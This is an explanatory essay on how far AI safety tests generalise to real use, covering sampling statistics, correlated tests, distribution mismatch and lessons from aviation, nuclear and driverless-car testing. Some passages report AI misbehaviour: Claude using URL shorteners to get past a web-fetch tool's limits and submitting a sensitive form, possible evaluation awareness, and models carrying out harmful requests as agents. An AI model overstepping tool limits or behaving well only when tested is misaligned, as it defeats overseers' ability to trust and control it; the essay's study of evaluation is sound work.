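# How representative must test conditions be for a safety demonstration to support a general safety claim?

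## What a safety demonstration is and what it is asked to prove

A safety demonstration is one or more tests in which a system behaves safely under conditions that the testers can state. Engineers run such tests on brakes and control software, and AI developers run them on new models before release. A general safety claim is about how the system behaves across a much wider range of conditions, most of which nobody has tested. For an AI model, these conditions of use include the users and what they type, the tools and settings, the length of the tasks, and the people who attack the model.

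A hypothetical company builds an office assistant on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Short chats, such as a question about a spreadsheet formula, will make up 95 percent of the assistant's requests. The other 5 percent will be long tasks in which it uses tools to read mailboxes, move files and fill in forms over many steps. Before release, the company presents 20 showcase scenarios to its customers, and the assistant behaves safely in all of them. It also passes 1,000 further tests. The company then announces that the assistant is safe for office work.

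The announcement could be false even if all 1,020 results are genuine. The company chose the showcase scenarios itself, perhaps after watching the assistant do well in them. A customer who knows only that there were 1,000 further tests cannot tell how many, if any, were long tasks, so those tests may be weaker evidence than they look.

### How developers test AI models

Developers study a model's behaviour through evaluations, in which testers give the model a set of inputs, record what it does and score the results against a standard. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts evaluations by what they measure. Some measure only the model's outputs. A benchmark, for instance, is a fixed set of questions that testers put to many models to compare their scores. Other evaluations measure what people can do with the model. In red-teaming, testers try to break through its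 safeguards. In an uplift study, they compare how people manage a task with the model and without it. Most of these measurements are proxies. For example, testers can measure whether a model shortens the planning of a biological attack, but they do not carry out an attack to see whether the model helps. CSET warns that a model that does well in an evaluation may not do well in real use.

The developer reports the results in a system card, which it publishes with the model. OpenAI describes the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate their safety risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, adds jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's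 restrictions), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), mental health conversations with simulated users, and tests of whether the model respects warnings. Pre-release tests are only part of the practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also covers monitoring and adversarial auditing.

Outside organisations do some of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites findings by METR, which evaluates AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) introduces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess OpenAI's models on site.

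General safety claims appear most openly in the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. One of the four supporting arguments rests on Anthropic's alignment assessment, in which the company examines the models for such behaviour. Anthropic uses the behaviour it has observed to draw a conclusion about behaviour nobody has observed, as the office-assistant company does, but with far more supporting work.

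### Five things "safe" can mean

The company's announcement could stand for several different claims, and evidence that is ample for one may be useless for another.

The easiest claim to establish is that the system can fail. One failure is enough, however unusual the test conditions, provided that testers can reproduce it and have scored it correctly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports examples. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. These cases show that Claude can do such things, but not how often it does them.

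The claim that a system never fails covers every possible case. To support it, testers must either try every possible input or show that the way the system is built rules out failure. Careful developers avoid making this claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This describes the result of a search, and a longer search might find such a jailbreak.

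A more useful claim is that the system fails less often than a stated rate. The failure rate is the share of cases, from a stated distribution, in which the system behaves unsafely. "Fewer than one request in a thousand" means little unless the company specifies which requests it means. The evidence is the number of failures in a sample of those requests, and statisticians can calculate an upper limit on the rate even if that number is zero. OpenAI reports a share of this kind for its GPT-5.4 Thinking model: the percentage of the model's messages that comply with policy in mental health conversations. But the users in those conversations are simulated and built to be adversarial, so inferring a rate for ordinary users would require a further argument.

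Developers often claim instead that a model is safer than its predecessor, or at least no worse. To support this claim, testers need to run both models through the same tests, and enough of them to tell a real difference from chance. The results are usually mixed. Anthropic found that in multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Whether the newer model is safer overall depends on how often each situation comes up.

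A new version of the office assistant could be safer for most requests and still be more dangerous overall. Suppose it halves the failure rate in short chats, which make up 95 percent of requests, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but doubles the rate in long tasks from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. In 200,000 requests, the old version would fail 38 times in short chats and 50 times in long tasks, for a total of 88 failures. The new version would fail 19 times in short chats and 100 times in long tasks, for a total of 119.

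Similar scores can mislead too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. He takes this as a sign of lost ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. He offers no measurement of this, but comparing scores does assume that the tests catch the new model's failures as well as they caught the old one's.

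The last claim is that the system is safe within stated conditions. The company might say that its assistant is safe in short chats with all tools switched off. It then needs tests that cover those conditions and a way to keep the assistant within them, since the claim no longer applies if an employee switches the tools back on. A developer can set out both parts in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI describes such arguments as a goal it is working towards and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Stating the conditions is an older difficulty. In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that users can justify their use of a program no better than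 they understand the environment they use it in, and that hardly any such environment has a formal definition.

### Why a failure and a pass carry different weight

No number of passed tests can prove that a system never fails, because the next case may fail, though a single failure is enough to disprove it. The best-known statement of this point is Dijkstra's remark that program testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". The remark appears in his short paper *Structured programming* and, with a worked example, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970).

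Dijkstra's university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying every possible multiplication would show whether the circuit is correct, but there are 2 to the power of 54 of them, and at some tens of microseconds each, the whole set would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime. Its users still want every possible multiplication to be correct, because nobody knows in advance which few they will need. Testers can try a sample, but it may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration is impossible as long as people treat the mechanism as a black box, and that they have to look at its structure. For programs, he wanted proofs based on the program text.

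The remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them, and that tests do show whether it works on the inputs they cover. One could run a date function on every day within 10,000 years of today, some seven million cases, and then claim that it works for exactly those days. The office assistant cannot be tested on every input, because ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already allow 10 to the power of 40 sequences. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so passing a test once does not show that the assistant will act safely the next time it gets the same request. Dijkstra's own remedy, proof, is not yet available, since a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and nobody knows how to derive from them a proof that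 it will act safely.

For claims about rates, the asymmetry weakens and can reverse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. The test uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. When the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a test with no harmful outputs lowers the odds of the higher rate by about a quarter, while a single harmful output raises them by about half, so the failure is stronger evidence. When the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. At 1 in 100, testers should expect about five failures, so even a single failure is fewer than expected and, by Kaur's formula, favours the lower rate, although it still refutes the claim that the model never fails.

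Kaur treats separately the question of whether a model can produce a certain output at all, under any elicitation method. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can, as long as the procedure rarely gives false positives, but a test that finds no failures is almost no evidence that it cannot, because the test would probably miss a sufficiently rare output even if the model could produce it.

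Failures may also weaken a general claim without refuting it. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What it takes to get from tests to use

Passed tests can support a claim about rates, comparisons or stated conditions, but only if they also provide evidence about untested cases. Kaur lists three requirements for this.

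A demonstration needs enough tests to tell a real difference from chance. The 20 showcase scenarios would be too few even if the company had picked them at random, because an assistant that fails one request in twenty would still pass all 20 more than a third of the time.

The tests must also match how people use the system. The test distribution is how often each kind of condition appears in the tests, and the deployment distribution is how often it appears in actual use. The office assistant's deployment distribution is 95 percent short chats and 5 percent long tasks, so 1,000 tests in the same proportions would include about 50 long tasks. Developers deliberately use different proportions when they want to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts, and OpenAI describes the challenging set as conversations that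 resemble hard examples from real use. A score on that set is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Test settings can also differ from those in deployment. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production.

A safety demonstration is especially misleading when its tasks are much shorter than the ones the assistant will do in actual use. Dijkstra observed that a program with very many components works only if each is almost certain to be correct, because the probabilities multiply. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. If the assistant acts safely in 999 steps out of 1,000, and the steps are independent, a 200-step task will contain at least one unsafe step about 18 percent of the time, while a test of single exchanges would show unsafe behavior only about 0.1 percent of the time.

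Finally, the results must hold beyond the exact items in the test. Kaur wants a pass to be evidence that the system has an underlying safety property, not that it has learned to pass. In the extreme case, a program that only stored a safe answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would score perfectly but have no safe answer to any new request. CSET compares the milder and more common version of this problem to a student who does well in an exam without understanding the subject. It notes that the problem can get worse when developers tune a system towards high scores or when the model has been exposed to the questions before the test.

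Even a million short chats would leave an assistant's behaviour on long tasks untested. Anyone who uses test results to predict behaviour in use therefore relies on a linking assumption, a premise that the results also hold there, for example that the assistant handles a mailbox as carefully as it handles a question about one. It helps when developers state these assumptions. Among the limitations of its August argument, Anthropic lists the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe". If so, the models' good behaviour in the assessment would be weaker evidence about their behaviour elsewhere, however many tests they had passed.

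## How much a run of passed tests proves when the tests are a fair sample

Suppose the linking assumption is true. The office-assistant company draws its 1,000 tests at random from the requests its customers will send, the tests are independent of each other, and the company scores every result correctly. No developer can meet these conditions before release, and most tests match real use much less closely. But under these conditions, only chance can make the test results differ from the results in real use, and the company can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

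### The bound from a clean run

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of tests. The assistant passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − p, and it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate still compatible with a clean run at 95 percent confidence, set that probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

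For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is therefore roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur credits its formal treatment to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If a system passes all 20 showcase scenarios, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 13.9 percent, or about one request in seven. The rule of three gives 15 percent. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the bound is 0.3 percent, or up to 600 failures in 200,000 requests.

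The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3 percent, fewer than one in 20 runs of 1,000 tests would have no failures. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower or even zero. It also does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.3 percent, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the tests. A bound can still be calculated if a test fails. With one failure in 1,000 tests, it rises to about 0.47 percent.

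The 0.3 percent bound also applies only to the whole mix of requests. Even if the assistant passes all of the 50 or so long tasks in the sample, its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 5.8 percent. To bring the bound for long tasks down to 0.3 percent, the company would have to test 1,000 of them, either by drawing about 20,000 requests at random or by sampling long tasks separately.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

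The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. For a clean run, it is the probability of passing every test if the failure rate is high, divided by the same probability if the rate is low:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low))^n

The odds of the higher failure rate after the tests are the odds before them multiplied by this ratio. For the company's 1,000 passes, the ratio is about 0.0001 if the choice is between failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which all but rules out the higher rate. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 0.41, so someone who began with even odds should still give the higher rate a probability of 29 percent. The evidence is much weaker in the second comparison because its strength depends on roughly the number of tests times the gap between the two rates, and that gap is tiny when both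 rates are tiny.

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to push that probability below 5 percent, and the largest of the paper's eight test suites has 2,100. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

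The paper is a preprint by a single author at the research arm of APIsec, a security company. That matters little for these figures, because the mathematics is standard and anyone can check it with a calculator. But Kaur assumes the failure rates, so the results show what a test of a given size could establish, not how safe any particular model is.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, so the regulator should require a result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a given failure rate from half that rate then takes 915 tests without a failure when the rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as a practical ceiling. For rates below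 about 1.4 in 100,000, passing all of them cannot shift the odds even by a factor of two, so Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

Showing that a model has improved takes more tests than supporting a claim about one model, because chance affects both scores. If an old version of the assistant fails once in 100 requests and the new version fails half as often, the company needs about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 520 tests of each, that chance drops to 23 percent.

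### Why related tests count for less

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often start from a few dozen templates and vary the names, wording or files. If the assistant handles one version of a request safely, it will probably handle the others safely, so each further version adds less information than an unrelated request would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

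design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of tests in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the company built its 1,000 tests from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, the effective sample size is 294 tests, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

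Kaur acknowledges that this correction is rough. A more exact beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template, gives a bound of about 0.6 percent with the same inputs. So even this weak correlation at least doubles the bound. If ρ were 1, the company would in effect have run 40 tests, and the bound would be 7.2 percent.

Repeating a prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted failures by prompt. The data support a failure rate of between 0.33 and 3.09 percent per prompt, but users experience the rate per response, which can't be calculated because the card does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The five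 responses to a prompt were also not independent, since on one of the four prompts the model gave harmful responses in about half of its samples.

### Failures too rare to test for

Decades before language models, engineers ran into the limits of what passed tests can prove in systems where one failure can kill many people. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

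Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so it runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Running one copy until it failed would take an average of 1,141,550 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the rate.

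Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. They fitted a trend to a real program's failure data and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

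The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can establish independence at such low rates. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for the others. The same caution applies to multiplying a language model's failure rate by that of a filter placed behind it.

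Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for some time without failing, when the observer knows nothing else about its reliability. They show that, under one mathematical model of that ignorance, the program has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. It would therefore have to run for a billion hours without failing before the observer could give it an even chance of running for another billion. For the office assistant, 1,000 passes would leave about an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 requests.

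Time is less of an obstacle for a language model, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. But they argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging results can be trusted. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the developer's scoring software cannot detect unsafe behaviour at all. An unsafe assistant would then have at least a 1 percent chance of a perfect score however many tests it took, so even a million clean results could not raise the odds that the assistant is safe by more than a factor of 100.

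### Test miles and driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It applies the equation above to driverless cars, with miles in place of tests. In the United States in 2013, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars cause deaths no more often than that, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

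The requirement falls steeply for more frequent events and rises steeply for claims of improvement:

| Outcome, with human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20 percent lower |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million | 65 million |

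The last column assumes that the cars really are 20 percent safer and gives the developer an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven enough miles to settle part of the question. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human crash rates. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were also significantly rarer. An earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, had found 80 percent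 fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20 percent improvement in the table.

The choice of comparison group could have inflated the result, since Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems. Most of the advantage therefore remains when the human drivers have modern cars too.

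The record is still too short to support a strong claim about deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.6 deaths on average, and more than half of records that long would contain none. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026. Even if nobody had died, that would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The driving record therefore supports a strong claim about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates but, taken alone, a much weaker one about deaths.

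### What prior knowledge adds

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. They may know that it is simple, that it differs only slightly from a trusted design, or that its makers have a good record. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. Engineers state how probable they considered each failure rate before the tests, then update those probabilities with the results. But hardly anyone can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate.

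Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of research on software reliability, asks for much less. The assessor states one or two beliefs that can be defended, and the method fills in everything else in the way least favourable to the system. Suppose the claim is that a program fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is willing to say only that the program is completely free of faults with probability θ. The worst case puts all the remaining probability on a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000, because that is the unacceptable rate a clean run has the most trouble ruling out. After n passes, the probability that the claim is false is then at most

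(1 − θ) × 0.999^n / (θ + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n)

Testers with no prior belief about the program need 2,995 tests without a failure to support this claim at 95 percent confidence. An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident that the program has no faults needs almost as many, 2,943, to reach the same confidence in the claim. One who starts at 90 percent needs only 747, and one who starts at 95 percent needs none.

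It is unrealistic to believe that a language model will never fail, but the method also works if the assessor believes only that failures are very rare. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the assistant's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, 755 tests without a failure are enough.

The obvious objection is that the claim then rests on the prior belief rather than the testing. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993 with an example from their own analysis. If a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours before its next failure, and the testers have time for only 1,000 hours, they essentially have to believe before they start that the program meets the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini accepted strong prior beliefs in principle if those beliefs had a scientific basis, but thought that for complex software they usually had none.

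A good track record can support a safety claim, but only weakly. If all n earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 percent after ten successes out of ten. Even this assumes that each success has been established and that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that no measure of similarity between software products exists. An assistant built on a new language model may have the same name and development team as its predecessor and still behave differently.

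By 2011 they were more interested in how such beliefs could be justified. They argued that good development practice should count as evidence that software may contain no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. They also complained that hardly anyone collects data on how well these practices work, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, examined how good such judgments are.

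Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults as an invitation to self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that a calculation can show when the grounds for confidence are weak. A stated prior at least shows where two people disagree. If the company is 90 percent confident that its assistant almost never fails and a customer is 50 percent confident, the customer needs about 2,200 more clean tests than the company does before accepting the same claim.

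## What is lost when the tests leave out or misweight conditions of use

The office-assistant company could report a bound of 0.3 percent because its 1,000 tests were a fair sample of its customers' requests. Before release it has no such sample, and short chats are quicker to write and score than long tasks. Suppose its testers therefore write 1,000 short chats and no long tasks, and the assistant passes them all. The calculated bound is still 0.3 percent, but it now applies only to short chats and doesn't cover the one customer request in twenty that will be a long task.

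Kaur states the problem in general terms, with Q as the test distribution and P as the deployment distribution. A run of tests drawn from Q without a failure limits the failure rate under Q but not under P, because the failures could all lie in a region that Q hardly ever reaches and P reaches almost every time. For example, an assistant that passed every test on short chats could still fail every time for a customer who used it only for long tasks.

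To get a bound back, the company needs a linking assumption between Q and P, but a fairly weak one is enough.

### A bound that allows for the mismatch

Requests can be divided into kinds. Assume for now that each kind is as likely to go wrong in use as in the tests. Let b be the upper bound from the tests, and let u, the uncovered share, be the fraction of use made up of kinds that no test resembles. Let W be a number such that no covered kind is more than W times as common in use as in the tests.

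The failure rate in use is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's share of use times its chance of failure. For the covered kinds, the share of use is at most W times the share of tests, so together they contribute at most W times the failure rate on the test mix, which is at most W·b. For the uncovered kinds the chance of failure could be anything up to 1, so they contribute at most u. Therefore

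failure rate in use ≤ W·b + u

If the company tests only 1,000 short chats, they make up 100 percent of the tests but 95 percent of use, so W is 0.95 and u is 5 percent. The bound is 0.95 × 0.3 + 5, or about 5.3 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the untested long tasks. Running a million short chats would shrink b to almost nothing but leave the bound at 5 percent. If the company instead added 50 long tasks to its original 1,000 tests and the assistant passed those too, the bound would drop to 0.3 percent.

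If the company instead runs 500 tests of each kind, short chats are 1.9 times as common in use as in the tests, u is zero, and the bound is 0.57 percent. A separate 95 percent bound for each kind is about 0.6 percent, and the two hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. The even split gives a weaker bound than a proportional sample of the same size would, but it depends much less on guessing the mix of requests correctly. The table gives the bound for several test plans, both if long tasks make up the expected 5 percent of requests and if they make up 20 percent.

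| Tests passed | Bound if 5 percent of use is long tasks | Bound if 20 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short | 5.3 percent | 20.2 percent |
| 950 short, 50 long | 0.30 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 500 short, 500 long | 0.57 percent | 0.48 percent |
| 1,000 short, 200 long | 0.28 percent | 0.30 percent |

The bound of 5.3 percent assumes that the assistant fails every long task, which hardly anyone expects. The company may replace this worst case with a milder assumption, provided it states it. If it assumes that the failure rate on long tasks is at most ten times the bound for short chats, the overall bound falls to 0.43 percent, but the factor of ten is hard to justify. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, collect evidence that models behave differently as agents, when software gives them tools and lets them act over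 many steps. They cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, but it is reason enough not to infer the failure rate on long tasks from a clean record in short chats.

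Nuclear engineers have the same problem with protection systems, which shut down a reactor when its temperature, pressure or another reading leaves the safe range. Testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the computer-based system at Sizewell B, a British power station, to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The standard calculation requires the tests to follow the frequencies of real emergencies, which are uncertain. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how far the bound on the failure probability can rise when the real frequencies differ from those tested. Their scale factor is the W used here. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of event, which gives a bound of 0.1 percent. Only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If that kind makes up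 10.2 percent of real events instead of 0.2 percent, the bound rises to 4 percent. With 300 extra tests of that kind, it would have risen only to 0.22 percent.

W·b and u call for different work. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes a similar division for ordinary software, where an automatic solver can sometimes prove how a program behaves for a whole region of its inputs. In one example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about one input in 176. A single call to the solver proves that the monitor works on all smaller inputs, so the fault can affect at most 0.6 percent of inputs, even before anyone tests the remaining region. The tool then samples only inside that region. In experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, it needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. No solver can prove that a language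 model is safe across a region of its inputs, but the company can still copy the targeted sampling and run its next tests on long tasks.

### Representative in which respects?

No set of tests matches use in every respect, but the tests only need to match it in the features that change the chance of failure. For example, the test requests can name different employees and months from the customers' requests without making the result less reliable.

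Length is such a feature, but matching on length may not be enough. Suppose the assistant fails one in 50 long tasks that involve email from outside the customer's firm, because such email can contain hostile instructions, and one in 1,000 other long tasks. If outside email is involved in 10 percent of long tasks in the tests but 60 percent in use, the failure rate on long tasks would be 0.29 percent in the tests and 1.24 percent in use. Even if the company matched the share of long tasks exactly, its tests would understate their failure rate by a factor of about four. The bound assumes that each kind of task has the same chance of failure in the tests and in use, and "long tasks" is too coarse a kind to meet that assumption.

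Dividing the conditions of use into finer kinds fixes this problem but requires more tests. Ten features with two values each make 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 tests could not cover all of them. The company has to choose which features of real use its tests will match.

Medicine and the social sciences discuss this choice in terms of external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds in other settings. *Transporting*, an introduction for epidemiologists, distinguishes two versions of the question. Researchers may ask whether a result holds in the wider population from which they drew their sample, or whether it applies to a partly or wholly different population. Tests before release usually raise the second, harder question, because testers make the requests but the conclusion is about customers.

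Most of the argument has been about randomised trials, which compare people who receive a treatment with people who do not and let chance decide who gets it. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright wrote the best-known recent critique, *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*. They argue that an estimate applies only to the people in the trial and that extending it to any other group, even the population they came from, needs justification. According to *Randomised trials in context*, Cartwright holds that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of its participants, but that separate evidence is needed to show it will help people elsewhere.

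Cartwright holds that the two settings must share whatever the effect depended on. She describes a treatment as having a capacity, a stable potential that produces its effect only in suitable surroundings. *When randomization is not enough* applies the idea to conflicting trials of beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, and compares a capacity to a seed that can become a tree only in fertile soil. The office assistant could have a capacity of this sort. Suppose it deletes nothing important in the tests because it always asks first and a tester always answers. A customer then runs it overnight, when nobody is there to answer. The model, the task and the files may be identical, but the good behaviour in the tests depended on having someone there to answer.

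*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a study of medical advice by Bean and colleagues. In the study, 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and some with whatever they normally used. The models did well on the scenarios when tested alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who did not, partly because they left out information the models needed. Tests of the models alone missed this problem because they did not include users.

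Cartwright's argument shows what a developer must justify but is less helpful on how to justify it. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim offer a method. In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Pearl, 2018), Pearl welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's stand on the status of randomised trials but was puzzled by how they presented the alternatives. His own alternative, described in *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), is a theory of transportability, which determines when researchers may apply an experimental result to a population where they can only observe.

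Their first example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If age changes the effect, and people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the repair is to reweight:

effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers who are that age)

The earlier calculation of the office assistant's 88 and 119 failures had the same form, with task length instead of age.

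Suppose the researchers recorded language skill, which in the example is correlated with age but does not influence the treatment's effect, and found that it differs between the cities. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would make it wrong. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the right formula depends on why the populations differ, which researchers cannot learn from the statistics alone. Their method therefore starts from a diagram in which researchers mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. By leaving a mechanism unmarked, they assume that it is the same in both. If they mark every mechanism, they can conclude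 nothing about the second setting from the experiment in the first.

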